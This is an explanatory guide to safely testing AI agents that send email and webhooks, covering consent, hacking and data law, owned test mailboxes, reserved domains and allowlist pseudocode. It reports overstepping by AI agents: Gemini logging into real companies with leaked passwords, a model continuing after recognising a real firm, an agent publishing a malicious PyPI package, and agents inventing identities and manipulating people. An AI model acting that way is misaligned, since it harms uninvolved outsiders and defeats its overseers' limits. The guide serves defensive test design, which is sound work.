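After the Minnesota affair, the Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* spelled out what its developers agree to. Anyone may study the public code and mailing lists, but experiments on developers need the explicit agreement of each person involved, with full disclosure. By inviting patches, developers have consented to patches sent in good faith, but not to deliberately flawed ones. Similarly, an office assistant's client who gave out an address for real invoices has not agreed to receive test ones.

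A tester who wants human recipients should tell them what a volunteer would want to know, including what kinds of message the assistant can send, the most they could receive, who will read their replies and how they can stop the test. The tester can't tell them what the messages will contain, because the test is meant to find that out, so limits outside the agent have to make up for some of the missing information. A volunteer can reasonably agree to "at most five emails, with no attachments" if the mail system enforces it, but hardly to "whatever the agent decides to send".

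People can consent to a test even when it depends on surprise. A phishing test, for example, tries to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and someone who knows when the message will arrive won't fall for it. For such cases, the Belmont Report allows researchers to tell volunteers that some features of the study will stay hidden until the end. The secrecy must be truly necessary, it must not hide any risk that is more than minimal, and researchers must have a plan for explaining everything afterwards.

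To apply this to AI-written phishing, a tester could ask volunteers to sign up for several weeks. They agree that the agent may look up public information about them and that some of the emails they receive may be deceptive, but they don't learn which ones. The links lead to the tester's own page, which counts the click and stores no passwords. At the end, the tester shows each volunteer the messages, explains how the agent produced them and offers to delete the data. *The Menlo Report* discusses an argument for skipping this debriefing in phishing studies, that people may suffer more from learning that researchers deceived them than from the deception itself. The argument is much weaker for volunteers, who knew that deception was possible. But knowing this probably also makes them more alert than usual, so they may click less often than strangers would.

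Phishing tests at work are a less clear case, because employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each person. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader defended the Minnesota study by comparing it to these tests. Another replied that a senior person signs off on such tests and that employees have usually accepted terms for using the company's systems. This authorises the test, but it is only weak consent, since few people can refuse their employer's terms. The Belmont commission said that pressure from people in authority can make consent involuntary. A manager who asks the team to volunteer their inboxes for an agent test should make it easy to say no.

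### One polite email

Many people will find this excessive for a single courteous message. The same LWN reader called the Minnesota affair "rather trivial timewasting" and thought it absurd to invoke codes of ethics written in response to medical atrocities. Binksmith defended the AI Village's thank-you emails in a similar way.

One of the researchers who had first complained about the Minnesota study answered that wasting people's time in an experiment without their consent is also a harm. This is true, but the number of messages is a better argument that the harm matters. A reliability test takes dozens of runs, and 50 emails at one minute each take up most of an hour of the recipients' time. Other testers may write to the same people, because they look for addresses in the same public places. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on how researchers recruit software developers for surveys,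 discusses the concern that open-source developers probably never meant their work to be used for research. The kernel developers discourage even openly declared surveys because, they write, they already receive far too much email.

The agent's unpredictability also means the tester can't be sure its emails will be polite. The Princeton researchers could at least read their templates before sending them. An agent writes a new message each time, so the tester discovers a bad one only after the recipient has received it. If only one in a hundred messages is offensive or misleading, a test of 50 emails has about a 39% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

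Neither answer works against a tester who sends only one email, reads it first and addresses it to a company's general enquiries desk. This is not a serious wrong. But the tester could have sent the same email to a mailbox they own with little extra effort and learned the same thing about the agent. Saving a few minutes of setup is a poor reason to impose on someone, even slightly.

### Experiments that people accept without consent

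Discrimination audits are a harder objection to requiring consent. Researchers send employers pairs of invented job applications that differ only in one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity, and compare the replies. The employers haven't agreed to take part, and they spend time on applicants who don't exist. Many researchers still consider these audits justified, because they uncover a serious injustice and employers who knew about the audit would behave better than usual.

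So consent can't be an absolute requirement. But the reasons that support a discrimination audit are mostly absent from an agent test. The audit examines the conduct of an employer, whose fair treatment of applicants is a matter of public interest, whereas a client who gets a stray invoice summary isn't suspected of anything. The auditor also writes the applications in advance and knows how many will go out. Finally, an auditor can't learn from a simulation how real employers treat applications, but a tester can see what an assistant sent by using a mailbox the tester owns.

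Unsolicited research email can also be defensible because it helps the recipient. Utz, Michels and colleagues sent 115,000 websites automated notices about their privacy problems and found that the notices had a significant effect on whether the problems got fixed. Testers should be careful with this argument, because the AI Village agents also believed they were offering NGOs something valuable.

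The case for requiring consent is less clear for agents whose job is to deal with strangers, such as one that negotiates prices or calms angry customers. The tester needs to know how people respond to these agents, and has a reason similar to the auditor's for not warning them. Volunteers who agree to some secrecy are still the better first choice. If they behave too differently from real customers, getting consent conflicts with learning how customers respond, and an ethics board or another independent reviewer should decide what to do rather than the people who want the result.

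### What real recipients could teach

Unlike a mailbox the tester owns, real recipients can misread a message, forward it to a colleague, take it as a threat or get angry. The Princeton team learned from its recipients that harmless-looking questions can frighten people, which it wouldn't have learned from an automated receiver.

A tester who does research without consent risks losing the results. The Minnesota paper was withdrawn, the Princeton data were deleted and the Zurich results were left unpublished. But these cases are well known because they went wrong, and a study that nobody complained about would have kept its data. They therefore don't show how likely the loss is, or that such research usually fails.

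It is better to use an owned mailbox to check what the agent sent, and to ask volunteers how the message struck them. Some uncertainty remains, because people who volunteer to receive an AI agent's test emails are probably more patient with them than people who didn't volunteer, such as Rob Pike.

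## What do the law and security practice require?

In law and in security testing, authorisation means permission from someone entitled to give it, for particular systems, actions and dates. A willing volunteer may not have that authority. A client's bookkeeper can agree to receive test invoices, for example, but only the client company can let a tester's agent log in to its accounting system. If another company hosts the system, that company may also have to agree.

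In a penetration test, hired security testers try to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Most of this work would be illegal without the client's authorisation.

### Rules of engagement

The standard guide to planning such a test is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008). GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government contract template, still lists it as a reference. The team and the client sign a written plan before the test begins. Many also sign rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. These rules contain the same information as the plan and also permit attacks that the client's own policies would normally forbid.

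The last column of the table applies the guide's main requirements to the office assistant.

| Subject | What the guide asks for | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | The systems and their network addresses | The test mailbox and the tester's own webhook address |
| Excluded targets | Systems that are off limits, by address and preferably also by name | The real client and the real accounting system |
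| Permitted actions | The type and level of testing, down to how the team will obtain passwords | At most 50 emails and 50 webhook calls |
| Prohibited actions | Wording that leaves no room for interpretation | Opening accounts, posting in public, writing to any other address |
| Time and origin | Working hours and the addresses the test comes from | Start and end dates, and the one account that sends |
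| Data | How the team stores, transmits and deletes it | Invented invoices, with a date for deleting the messages |
| Incidents | What counts as one, whom to call and who may restart the test | Any message to an outside address, and a named person who stops the runs |

An agent may need the row on prohibited actions to rule out inventing identities and bothering strangers, as the AI Security Institute found, though a human team hardly would. Because a list of prohibitions can't cover everything an agent might think of, the tester should treat any action the rules don't mention as forbidden.

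Under NIST's guide, testers may depart from the plan only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it. NIST also advises them to reread the plan during the test. An agent can't sign anything or answer for a breach, so the rules bind the people who run it. Those people must also log each action with its time, tool and origin, which NIST recommends partly as a defence against false accusations. If a stranger complains about an invoice email, the tester can check the log to see whether the agent sent it.

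### The bug-bounty rule

In a bug bounty, the owner publishes a list of products, gives anyone permission to look for security flaws in them and pays for useful reports. In the first year of its rewards for flaws in generative AI products, Google received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

Bounty programmes commonly apply the same rule as consented-target testing to human researchers, requiring them to use only accounts that they own or whose holders have agreed. For example, to show that one user of a mail service can read another's messages, a researcher opens two accounts and tries to get into one from the other. This tests for the same flaw as trying to get into a stranger's account would, but puts only the researcher's own messages at risk.

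The law is another reason for the rule, since permission to use a shared service usually covers only the user's own account. The US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, updated in May 2022, gives opening someone else's account as an example of conduct that prosecutors may charge.

### Laws that a stray action can break

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring this charge only if nobody with the authority to permit the access had done so and the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised.

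In 2022, the Department of Justice first instructed prosecutors that they should also decline a case if the defendant was doing good-faith security research. The research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and the researcher must design it to avoid harm. The policy gives defendants no rights in court. It also doesn't affect civil liability under the Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, so a company that suffers a loss may still sue.

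Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised, even if they cause no damage and steal no data. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or risk doing so. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that they lack authorisation.

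An ordinary email to the wrong person is unlikely to break either law, because mail servers exist to accept messages from strangers. A webhook call is riskier. If the office assistant finds the accounting system's secret value in an old email and uses it without the owner's permission, that is close to logging in with someone else's password.

Laws on unsolicited email mostly concern advertising. The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 applies to messages whose main purpose is commercial promotion, including a single message to a business. It doesn't require the recipient's prior consent, but senders must identify themselves truthfully, avoid deceptive subject lines, give a postal address and offer a way to opt out. British and EU rules are stricter and generally require an individual's consent to marketing email, with an exception for existing customers. An invoice summary isn't marketing, and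 the AI Village's thank-you emails probably weren't either, so these laws allow many emails that recipients would object to. An agent that writes sales emails needs a closer legal check than the office assistant does.

Data-protection law is most likely to matter for the assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart cover any information about an identifiable person, including a name on an invoice. Accidentally sending that invoice to the wrong person can be a data breach. The organisation responsible for the data must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A test with real invoices still uses real people's data, so some duties apply even when the tester owns the mailbox. Invented invoices avoid most of this problem and take little effort to make.

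### When the agent chose the action

Some of the law is settled. A model can't be a defendant, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible. Somebody who tells an agent to break into a particular company is in much the same legal position as somebody who uses any other hacking program.

The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it means a person who acts on another's behalf by agreement. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that directly applying the law of human agents isn't the best way to understand or manage them. They still use that law to identify what can go wrong, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Companies can still be liable for what their software tells people. In one case Desai and Riedl mention, Air Canada was held liable after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger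 wrong advice about a fare.

Both hacking laws require knowledge, and what counts as knowing is the harder question. Suppose a model guesses the password of a real website that it treats as part of an exercise, while the engineers believe the network is closed. No person knows the facts that make the access unauthorised. Prosecutors often prove knowledge by pointing to the barrier the defendant got past, but that is weaker evidence in a hacking exercise, where the permitted targets have passwords too.

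A model may work out that the company is real and continue, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. If an employee did this, a court might attribute the employee's knowledge to the employer, but whether it would treat a model's written reasoning the same way is untested. There is much less doubt once a person learns from the transcript that the company is real and lets the run continue.

A civil claim for negligence depends on whether the tester took reasonable care, not on whether they had such knowledge. After the incidents of 2026, a tester can hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent with an open connection might act outside the exercise.

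### The provider's terms

A tester who owns a mailbox usually doesn't own the service that runs it. The mail provider decides how many messages an account may send and whether a program may send them. The company that hosts the tester's webhook also sets rules. The mail provider may mistake fifty test emails for spam, even though they all go to the tester, and suspend the account before the test is finished.

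NIST warns penetration testers that a test run over somebody else's network may look malicious to the staff who monitor that network, and may break the network provider's policies. If part of the client's system sits on another company's network, that company usually has to agree to the plan in writing as well. For an agent test that sends a handful of ordinary emails, reading the provider's terms is enough. Before sending thousands of messages or anything that imitates an attack, the tester should ask for written permission.

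The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s agents used GitHub accounts they had set up themselves, but AISI reports that GitHub confirmed some of their actions broke its terms of service. The two organisations then had to remove what the agents had left on the platform and notify the users the agents had dealt with.

Breaking a provider's terms is usually a breach of contract, not a crime. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors not to bring a case merely because somebody broke the terms of a website that anyone can join, for instance by using a banned pseudonym. If the provider clearly withdraws permission, for example in a letter telling the user to stop, the department treats further access as unauthorised.

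### Was Google's incident like a bug bounty?

Google has defended its Gemini incident much as a bug hunter would. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying that the company's security team has long reported problems it finds in other people's systems, "even if it's as simple as a weak password". She added that Google made sure the three companies knew. A Google spokesperson said the company had also notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

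The comparison to a bug bounty is partly fair, because the companies learned of real weaknesses and the model stopped each time, reportedly without retrieving any information. But a bug bounty begins with an owner's invitation, and nothing in Google's account suggests that these three companies had issued one. Reporting a flaw afterwards can't supply the missing permission, because the legal test is whether the access was authorised when it happened.

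Gemini also went further than it needed to if the aim was to report a flaw. In two of the three cases, it found login details in public software repositories (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*) and used them to log in. A researcher who finds a leaked password can warn its owner without trying it.

A bug hunter is also expected to report promptly. The break-ins took place in May, and Irregular says it told the developers in late July, so the companies may have gone two months or more without a warning. Google disclosed nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. According to Kerns, Google said this was because "the model acted appropriately".

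The exercise also doesn't fit the American definition of good-faith research, because Irregular was measuring Gemini's abilities, not trying to make the three real companies' websites safer. Google's other description of the event, "mistaken identity", is a better defence. It may excuse the break-in, since someone who honestly believes that a system belongs to the exercise doesn't know that the access is unauthorised.

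### Contracts with outside evaluators

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) sees the incidents at Irregular largely as a problem of managing a supplier. OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. That explains the open connection, but not why some models stopped when they recognised a real company and others carried on.

A contract can prevent such misunderstandings by assigning each task. If a company hires an evaluator to test its office assistant, the contract might make the evaluator responsible for owning the test mailbox and checking the network settings, and the company responsible for replacing the real addresses in the contact list. It should also specify who can stop the runs and who contacts any stranger who receives an email by mistake. NIST suggests that outside testers accept some of the risk and may be liable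 for damage they cause, and that lawyers on both sides settle any limits on that liability.

Scope and liability clauses are of little use if the test environment doesn't work as both sides believe. A column in SC Media proposes three additions for this case:

- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the list of targets, and the model and its safeguards.
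- It notifies every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test.
- A customer can ask it to check which old runs used the faulty settings.

The record of each run's network access matters most, because the other two depend on it. With a reliable one, Anthropic could have looked up the affected runs instead of searching transcripts for them. For a small customer that can't search millions of transcripts, the right to have old runs checked may be the only way to find out whether its agent reached anyone.

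The contract binds only the two companies that sign it. It can determine which of them pays for a stray action, but it can't authorise the agent to enter an outsider's system or stop the outsider from suing either of them.

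## Which targets really belong to the tester?

A target belongs to the tester if the tester controls its name, the machine behind that name and who can read what arrives, and if nobody else can take over any of these before the test ends.

For the office assistant, the tester might register a domain and create a mailbox there to stand in for the client's. The tester controls the name because only they can edit the domain's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory where a sending server looks up which machine receives the domain's mail. They control the machine if they run or rent it. They control who reads the mail if nobody else has a login and no rule copies messages elsewhere. With a free webmail address, the provider owns the name and the machine, and can suspend the account during a test.

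The tester has to keep control of the targets for a while after the last run. A mail server that can't deliver a message usually keeps trying for several days, so a summary sent on a Friday may arrive the following week.

The table applies these conditions to the usual kinds of receiver.

| Receiver | Who controls the name | Who controls the machine | Who else can read what arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
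| Capture server on the tester's computer | No name needed, since it takes mail for any address | The tester | Anyone on the network who can reach it |
| Hosted test inbox | The provider | The provider | The provider, and colleagues the tester invites |
| Catch-all inbox on the tester's domain | The tester | The tester or a mail host | The mail host, and anyone with the password |
| Mail provider's simulator address | The provider | The provider | The provider |
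| Webhook server on the tester's computer | Nobody can register `localhost` | The tester | Other users of the computer |
| Public webhook receiver on the tester's domain | The tester | The tester or a hosting company | The hosting company |
| Hosted request inspector | The company that runs it | The same company | The company, and sometimes anyone with the address |

A rented server can reasonably be counted as an owned target if the invoices are invented and only the tester has the login, though strictly speaking it isn't one, because the hosting company's staff could read its disk. Hosted test inboxes, simulator addresses and request inspectors are only consented targets, because the company that runs them can change or close them and sets the terms for what the tester may send.

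### Choosing an inbox

Mailpit is a free program that imitates a mail server on the tester's own computer. It accepts mail for any address and, by default, delivers none of it. *Giving our agent a test inbox it can read by itself*, an unsigned guide to using Mailpit with a coding agent, warns that models guess plausible recipients such as `user@gmail.com`. Mailpit catches such a message before it can reach a stranger. It also shows what the application handed over, including attachments and blind copies. It can't show whether the intended recipient would have received the email, because the message never meets another company's server or spam filter.

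A capture server can still leak messages. Mailpit can relay a captured message through a real mail server or automatically forward mail to fixed addresses, according to the user notes *Mailpit*, so the tester has to make sure both features are off. The guide's start command also runs Mailpit without a password in Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. By default, Docker makes the inbox reachable from other computers on the network.

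The guide lets the agent read and clear the inbox, which suits a programmer who wants the agent to check its own work. But in a test of whether the agent reports truthfully, the agent shouldn't be able to clear the inbox, because the messages in it are the evidence.

A hosted test inbox does the same job on a provider's servers, which helps if the assistant runs in the cloud and can't reach the tester's computer. Mailtrap, which sells such inboxes, offers a separate one for each run and forwards messages only to recipients the tester has confirmed. Its customers can review an email in the test inbox and then switch the application to live sending. This switch is the main danger, because a captured email may still carry the real client's address, and only a setting in the application keeps the email from reaching the client. The tester should therefore replace real addresses even when a capture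 server seems to make this unnecessary.

A catch-all inbox receives mail for every address at a domain, even those nobody has set up. The tester can use a new address for each run, as smtp.dev's *Test Inboxes for AI Agents* recommends. If the assistant misspells the part before the @ sign, the message still arrives, but if it misspells the domain, the message goes to whoever owns that domain. Mail to a catch-all crosses the public mail system, so its arrival is better evidence that the client would have received it than its arrival at a capture server would be. The client's spam filter may still be stricter.

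Anyone can send mail to a catch-all address, so the tester may mistake a stranger's spam for the agent's work. At smtp.dev, one set of credentials gives access to all mail in the test domain, so an agent that has them can read messages from other runs. The service delivers outgoing mail only to accounts inside the test domain, but an agent with another way to send mail can still reach outside addresses.

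Some mail providers also offer simulator addresses that produce a chosen outcome. AWS's *Sending test emails in Amazon SES with the simulator* lists addresses for Amazon's email service, SES, that simulate a successful delivery, a rejected message, an out-of-office reply, a spam complaint and a blocked recipient. They respond only to mail sent through SES, and the tester can't open the messages there to check an invoice. They are useful for finding out whether the assistant tells its user when delivery fails, reports success anyway or tries a different address. Using them also avoids the harm that failures at invented addresses can do to the sender's reputation with other mail providers. But the simulator address for a rejected message begins with `bounce@simulator`, so the model can tell what to expect.

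For the office assistant, it makes sense to start with Mailpit, using addresses on the tester's own domain, and then move to a catch-all on that domain once the emails look right. If a setting is wrong in the first stage, the emails still go to the tester.

### Choosing a webhook receiver

The simplest receiver for `post_webhook` is a small program on the tester's computer that records each request. Its address contains `localhost`, a name that always points back to the machine making the call. If the assistant runs in a container or in the cloud, `localhost` means that container or cloud machine, so the request misses the tester's program and may reach a different program listening there. Even when the request reaches the tester's program, the test covers only what the assistant sent, because the request never crossed the internet.

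A public receiver on the tester's own domain covers the rest of the route, including encryption and firewalls. Automated scanners constantly probe public web servers, so the receiver should require a secret value with each request. Otherwise its log will contain calls the agent never made. When shutting the receiver down, the tester has to remove its DNS entry before giving up the rented server. Otherwise the hosting company may assign the same network address to another customer, who will then receive any further webhook calls.

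Hosted request inspectors save the tester from running a server. Webhook.site, one of the best known, gives each visitor a random web address and email address and displays whatever arrives. According to Webhook.site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who knows the identifier in a free address can read its data. The agent needs the full address to make the call, so it can read the data too. Anyone who sees the transcript while the address still works can also read the data, including any invoices the agent sent there.

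Free addresses expire after seven days and stop accepting messages after 100. A test that sends 50 emails and 50 webhook calls to the same free address would reach that limit, so if the assistant sent one of them twice, the inspector would reject the last message and the tester could miss the duplicate. Paid addresses require a login to read and have no such limit, although Webhook.site makes only the latest 10,000 messages available. Paying customers can also set up automatic forwarding, which a tester should check for before reusing a colleague's address.

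### Names and addresses that nobody can register

Internet standards set aside a few names for testing and documentation. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (RFC 2606; Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) reserved four endings and recorded three reserved domains, partly because test software can "escape" and run on the real internet. *Special-Use Domain Names* (RFC 6761; Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013) later specified how software should treat each name. The table shows what should happen when the assistant uses these names.

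| Name | What the DNS lookup returns | An email to it | A webhook call to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in `.test` | Nothing, unless the tester's own network provides an answer | Fails, or reaches the tester's server | Fails, or reaches the tester's server |
| Ends in `.localhost` | The address of the machine that asks | Stays on that machine | Reaches any program listening there |
| Ends in `.invalid` | Always "no such name" | Fails | Fails |
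| Ends in `.example` | Nothing on the public internet | Fails | Fails |
| `example.com`, `example.net`, `example.org` | A real address | Fails, because the domain accepts no mail | Reaches a real web server |

`.test` is the most useful of these because the tester can run working receivers under it on a private network. However, Cheshire and Krochmal warn that the same name may resolve differently on another network. `test.com` looks similar but isn't reserved.

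`example.com` is a poor dummy target for webhooks, though many people treat it as safe. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the reserved names, runs a web server there with a page explaining what the domain is for. IANA accepts in *Example Domains* that some misconfigured software will contact the server, but asks people not to build applications that depend on it. If the assistant posts an invoice to `example.com`, it sends the invoice to an organisation that has not agreed to the test.

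Email to `example.com` is safer but still a nuisance. The domain has a DNS entry declaring that it accepts no mail. *Fewer bad examples for mail* (2019), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, explains that mail sent there by mistake previously "worked badly" because the domain had only the address of a web server that handles no mail. Resend, a company that sends email for developers, refuses messages to `example.com` and `test.com` because failed deliveries hurt a sender's reputation.

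Some network addresses are reserved too. *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (RFC 5737; Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) describes three blocks of 256 addresses, beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. Nobody will ever be assigned one of these addresses, so a webhook call to one should fail. The blocks are meant for documents, not local networks, so the tester shouldn't put a receiver on them. The RFC advises network operators to filter out this traffic, but some may not, and the request can then leave the tester's network before it fails. A further block, beginning with 128.66, appeared in older examples but was never reserved and may belong to somebody.

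A private address such as 192.168.1.20 suits a local receiver. But every network can use the same private addresses, so in another office this one might belong to a colleague's printer.

#### Did Microsoft send example.com traffic to Japan?

In early 2026, TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic* described a real fault too broadly when it reported that Microsoft had routed email traffic for `example.com` to servers of Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese company known for industrial cables.

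The original report, *Microsoft mishandling example.com*, appeared on the TinyApps website on 1 January. It concerned the Outlook feature that finds mail servers when a user adds an account. In the author's tests, Outlook filled in two Sumitomo Electric servers for the dummy account `email@example.com`, on both Windows and macOS and on different networks. The public DNS entries for `example.com` were correct. The wrong servers came from a February 2020 entry in Microsoft's own database.

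An ordinary email to someone at `example.com` would therefore still have failed, as it should. The fault affected people who set up a dummy account in Outlook, which could then have sent the account's name and password to Sumitomo Electric. Microsoft has since stopped suggesting servers for the domain. TechRadar reported no evidence of malice or of leaked real passwords, and Microsoft had not yet explained how the entry got there.

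A reserved domain name can't protect a tester if the software gets its server addresses from a private list, so the tester should check which machine the assistant's mail program connects to before the first run.

### Why an unused name isn't enough

Irregular missed a real domain when it checked a fictional company's name, and then proposed repeating such checks before every run because new domains appear all the time. This would catch a company that took the name after Irregular built the scenario.

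But a check that a domain is unregistered is valid only at the moment it's made, and a stranger could register the domain during the run. The check also covers only the domains the tester looks up. Anyone can find out whether any exact domain is taken, but a fictional company's name could be registered under more than a thousand endings besides `.com`.

A stronger objection is that an agent published a malicious package on PyPI under a name in the setup instructions. No package had that name, so a check before the run would have found nothing wrong, and the agent was free to use it. An agent that can open accounts can take an unused name on a public service, whether it is a package name, a username or a webmail address. A made-up name therefore has to be one that neither a stranger nor the agent can register during the test.

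Nobody can claim a reserved name, because the standards forbid registering it. The tester can keep others from claiming an ordinary domain by registering it first and renewing it for as long as any test uses it. One domain is enough for many fictional companies, because the tester also controls all its subdomains. PyPI has no reserved ending like `.test`, but the tester can publish a harmless placeholder package under the made-up name. The agent then can't publish its own version without access to the tester's account.

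Publishing a placeholder package is itself a side effect on a public service, and the security companies whose systems ran the agent's package would probably install the placeholder too. PyPI may also remove it, because its rules treat an empty package that only holds a name as squatting. A private package registry inside the test avoids both problems, as long as the agent can't reach the public one.

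The tester can register the names used in the scenario, but also can't register every other name an agent might try. One model in Irregular's tests ended up at a site whose name only resembled the fictional company's, and an office assistant whose email fails could try a dozen plausible spellings of the client's domain. Irregular's repeated check is still worth making for names that nobody can own, such as fictional employees' names.

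Another objection is that reserved names reveal the test. Eastlake and Panitz intended `.invalid` for names that anyone can recognise as invalid at a glance, and `example.com` appears in many manuals in models' training data. A model that recognises a test may behave differently. An ordinary domain registered by the tester looks like any other, so it is worth renewing. Reserved names are still good for checking the software around the model, such as whether the application reports a failed delivery, because those checks don't depend on whether the model recognises the test.

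### Hidden outsiders

Messages sent to a target that seems to belong to the tester can still reach other people. An address such as `accounts@` may look like a mailbox but deliver to six colleagues. A company may also forward an absent employee's mail to a manager, or copy all incoming messages to an archive that other staff can search. These rules often apply to a whole domain, so registering a separate domain for tests is safer than adding a mailbox to the company's business domain.

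Automatic replies can reach someone who isn't part of the test. AWS explains that an out-of-office message goes to the email's return address, which may differ from the sender's address that people see. If the return address belongs to the customer-support team, each reply may open a support request that somebody has to close. And if the assistant answers automatic replies, it and another program can keep replying to each other endlessly. The tester should use a return address they own and turn off automatic replies at the receiver, unless the test is about them.

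Old test data can contain addresses that are no longer safe. If the tester lets a domain expire, somebody else can register it, set up a catch-all inbox and read every invoice summary that a forgotten script still sends there.

Invented email addresses are risky test targets. Mailgun, which sends email for other companies, warns that a made-up domain may already have an owner and a working mail system. Even if the domain accepts no mail, each message can cause lookups, connection attempts, retries and failure notices on other people's servers.

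The payment company Paddle found that customers trying out its test mode often entered fake addresses, and many of the resulting emails failed. To protect its reputation as a sender, it limited test emails to the domain of the account's main email address. This also protects strangers, even if the customer makes a mistake.

A made-up address can also cause trouble even if no test message is sent to it. The *Developer Guidelines* of OpenStack, an open-source cloud project, tell contributors to use reserved names in published code because spammers collect any email address they find there. If an address the assistant invented turns out to be real and appears in a published transcript, its owner may get spam for years, so the tester should replace it before publishing.

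## How are an agent's actions kept on those targets?

Besides owning the test mailbox, the tester has to stop the office assistant from sending messages to anyone else. The tester can do this in the prompt, in the code behind each tool, through the agent's credentials and on the network, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The prompt is weakest because the model may not follow it, whereas a network rule applies whatever the model does.

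A tester needs several layers of protection because a simple mistake can disable any one of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before its July incidents the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

In the examples below, the tester has registered a separate domain for the test. It is written here as `client-test.example` because the `.example` ending is reserved, so it can't be anyone's real domain. The domain has a catch-all inbox and a webhook receiver at `hooks.client-test.example`.

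### An instruction in the prompt

The prompt should tell the agent which targets it may use, what it may do there and what to do when it gets stuck. For the assistant, the prompt might read: "Send email only to addresses at client-test.example. If a message fails, stop and tell the user."

Anthropic advises writing such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In its tests, Irregular told both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. A model that believes it has no connection has reason to think a real website is part of the simulation. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open.

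The same mistake is easy to make in an office test. A tester might tell the assistant that "all contacts in this account are test contacts" after overlooking one old thread with the accountant's real address. The statement would be false, and the assistant would have good reason to think it is allowed to write to the accountant.

Leaving a boundary out of an agent's instructions is also risky. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models already trained to behave well.

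Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident showed that even a clear instruction loses its effect as a run goes on. An email the assistant reads during the test may also contain its own instructions, planted by an attacker or left over from a real conversation.

Adding an instruction to the prompt changes the assistant being tested. If the live assistant's prompt won't include the line about `client-test.example`, testing with that line may make the assistant look more careful than it will be. The other layers don't have this problem, because the prompt doesn't have to mention them.

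### A check in the tool's code

The code that sends the email can check every recipient against an allowlist (a list of permitted targets) and refuse any recipient not on it. Nylas, the email company, recommends giving the agent a single function for sending, with all the rules inside it.

The pseudocode below does this for both of the assistant's tools. `refuse` logs the attempt and cancels the whole call, so a message with one disallowed recipient reaches nobody.

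```
MAIL_DOMAINS  = { "client-test.example" }
WEBHOOK_HOSTS = { "hooks.client-test.example" }

send_email(message):
    envelope  = prepare(message)
    addresses = message.to + message.cc + message.bcc
                + envelope.recipients
    addresses = expand_groups(addresses)   # refuse if a group is unknown
    if addresses is empty: refuse
    for each address in addresses:
        domain = lowercase(text after the last "@")
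        if domain is not in MAIL_DOMAINS: refuse
    deliver(envelope)                      # nothing may add recipients now

post_webhook(url, data):
    repeat at most 3 times:
        parts = parse(url)
        if parts.scheme is not "https": refuse
        if lowercase(parts.host) is not in WEBHOOK_HOSTS: refuse
        reply = send(url, data, follow_redirects = no)
        if reply is not a redirect: return reply
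        url = full address that reply points to
    refuse
```

#### Email recipients

Mail servers deliver an email to the addresses on its envelope, a list that the sending server passes to the receiving one and that is separate from the To and Cc lines the reader sees. Someone who gets a hidden copy is on the envelope but usually not in the visible message. The check therefore has to cover the envelope as well as the To, Cc and Bcc fields, in case the application has added a recipient after the agent's call. For example, many companies automatically copy outgoing mail to a customer database.

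The check can miss recipients who are in a group. If the assistant's address book has a group called "Clients", the code must replace it with its members' addresses before running the check. A mailing list on another company's server is harder to expand, because its membership is stored only on that server. The tester should refuse such an address, even if the list's owner has agreed to receive the message.

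The code above allows email to any address at `client-test.example`, which is safe only because the tester owns every mailbox there. On the company's business domain, the same rule would let the assistant write to any colleague. Nylas describes this problem as "a correct domain on the wrong person" and offers a list of exact addresses as the stricter alternative.

Nylas also suggests a dry run, in which the agent writes the email and the tool returns the recipients without sending anything. Its guide recommends reviewing at least 14 days of dry runs by hand before an agent goes live. But the sample code returns only the To field, so a tester who uses it won't see Cc or Bcc recipients. The dry run should show the full list of recipients after expanding groups.

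The tool should set the sender and return address itself. If the agent can choose them, an undelivered message to a permitted address may still trigger a failure notice to a stranger.

#### Webhook addresses

A web address has several parts, and only the host determines which server the request reaches. A careless check looks for the permitted name anywhere in the text, or only at the start. It would accept this address:

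`https://hooks.client-test.example.billing.example/invoice`

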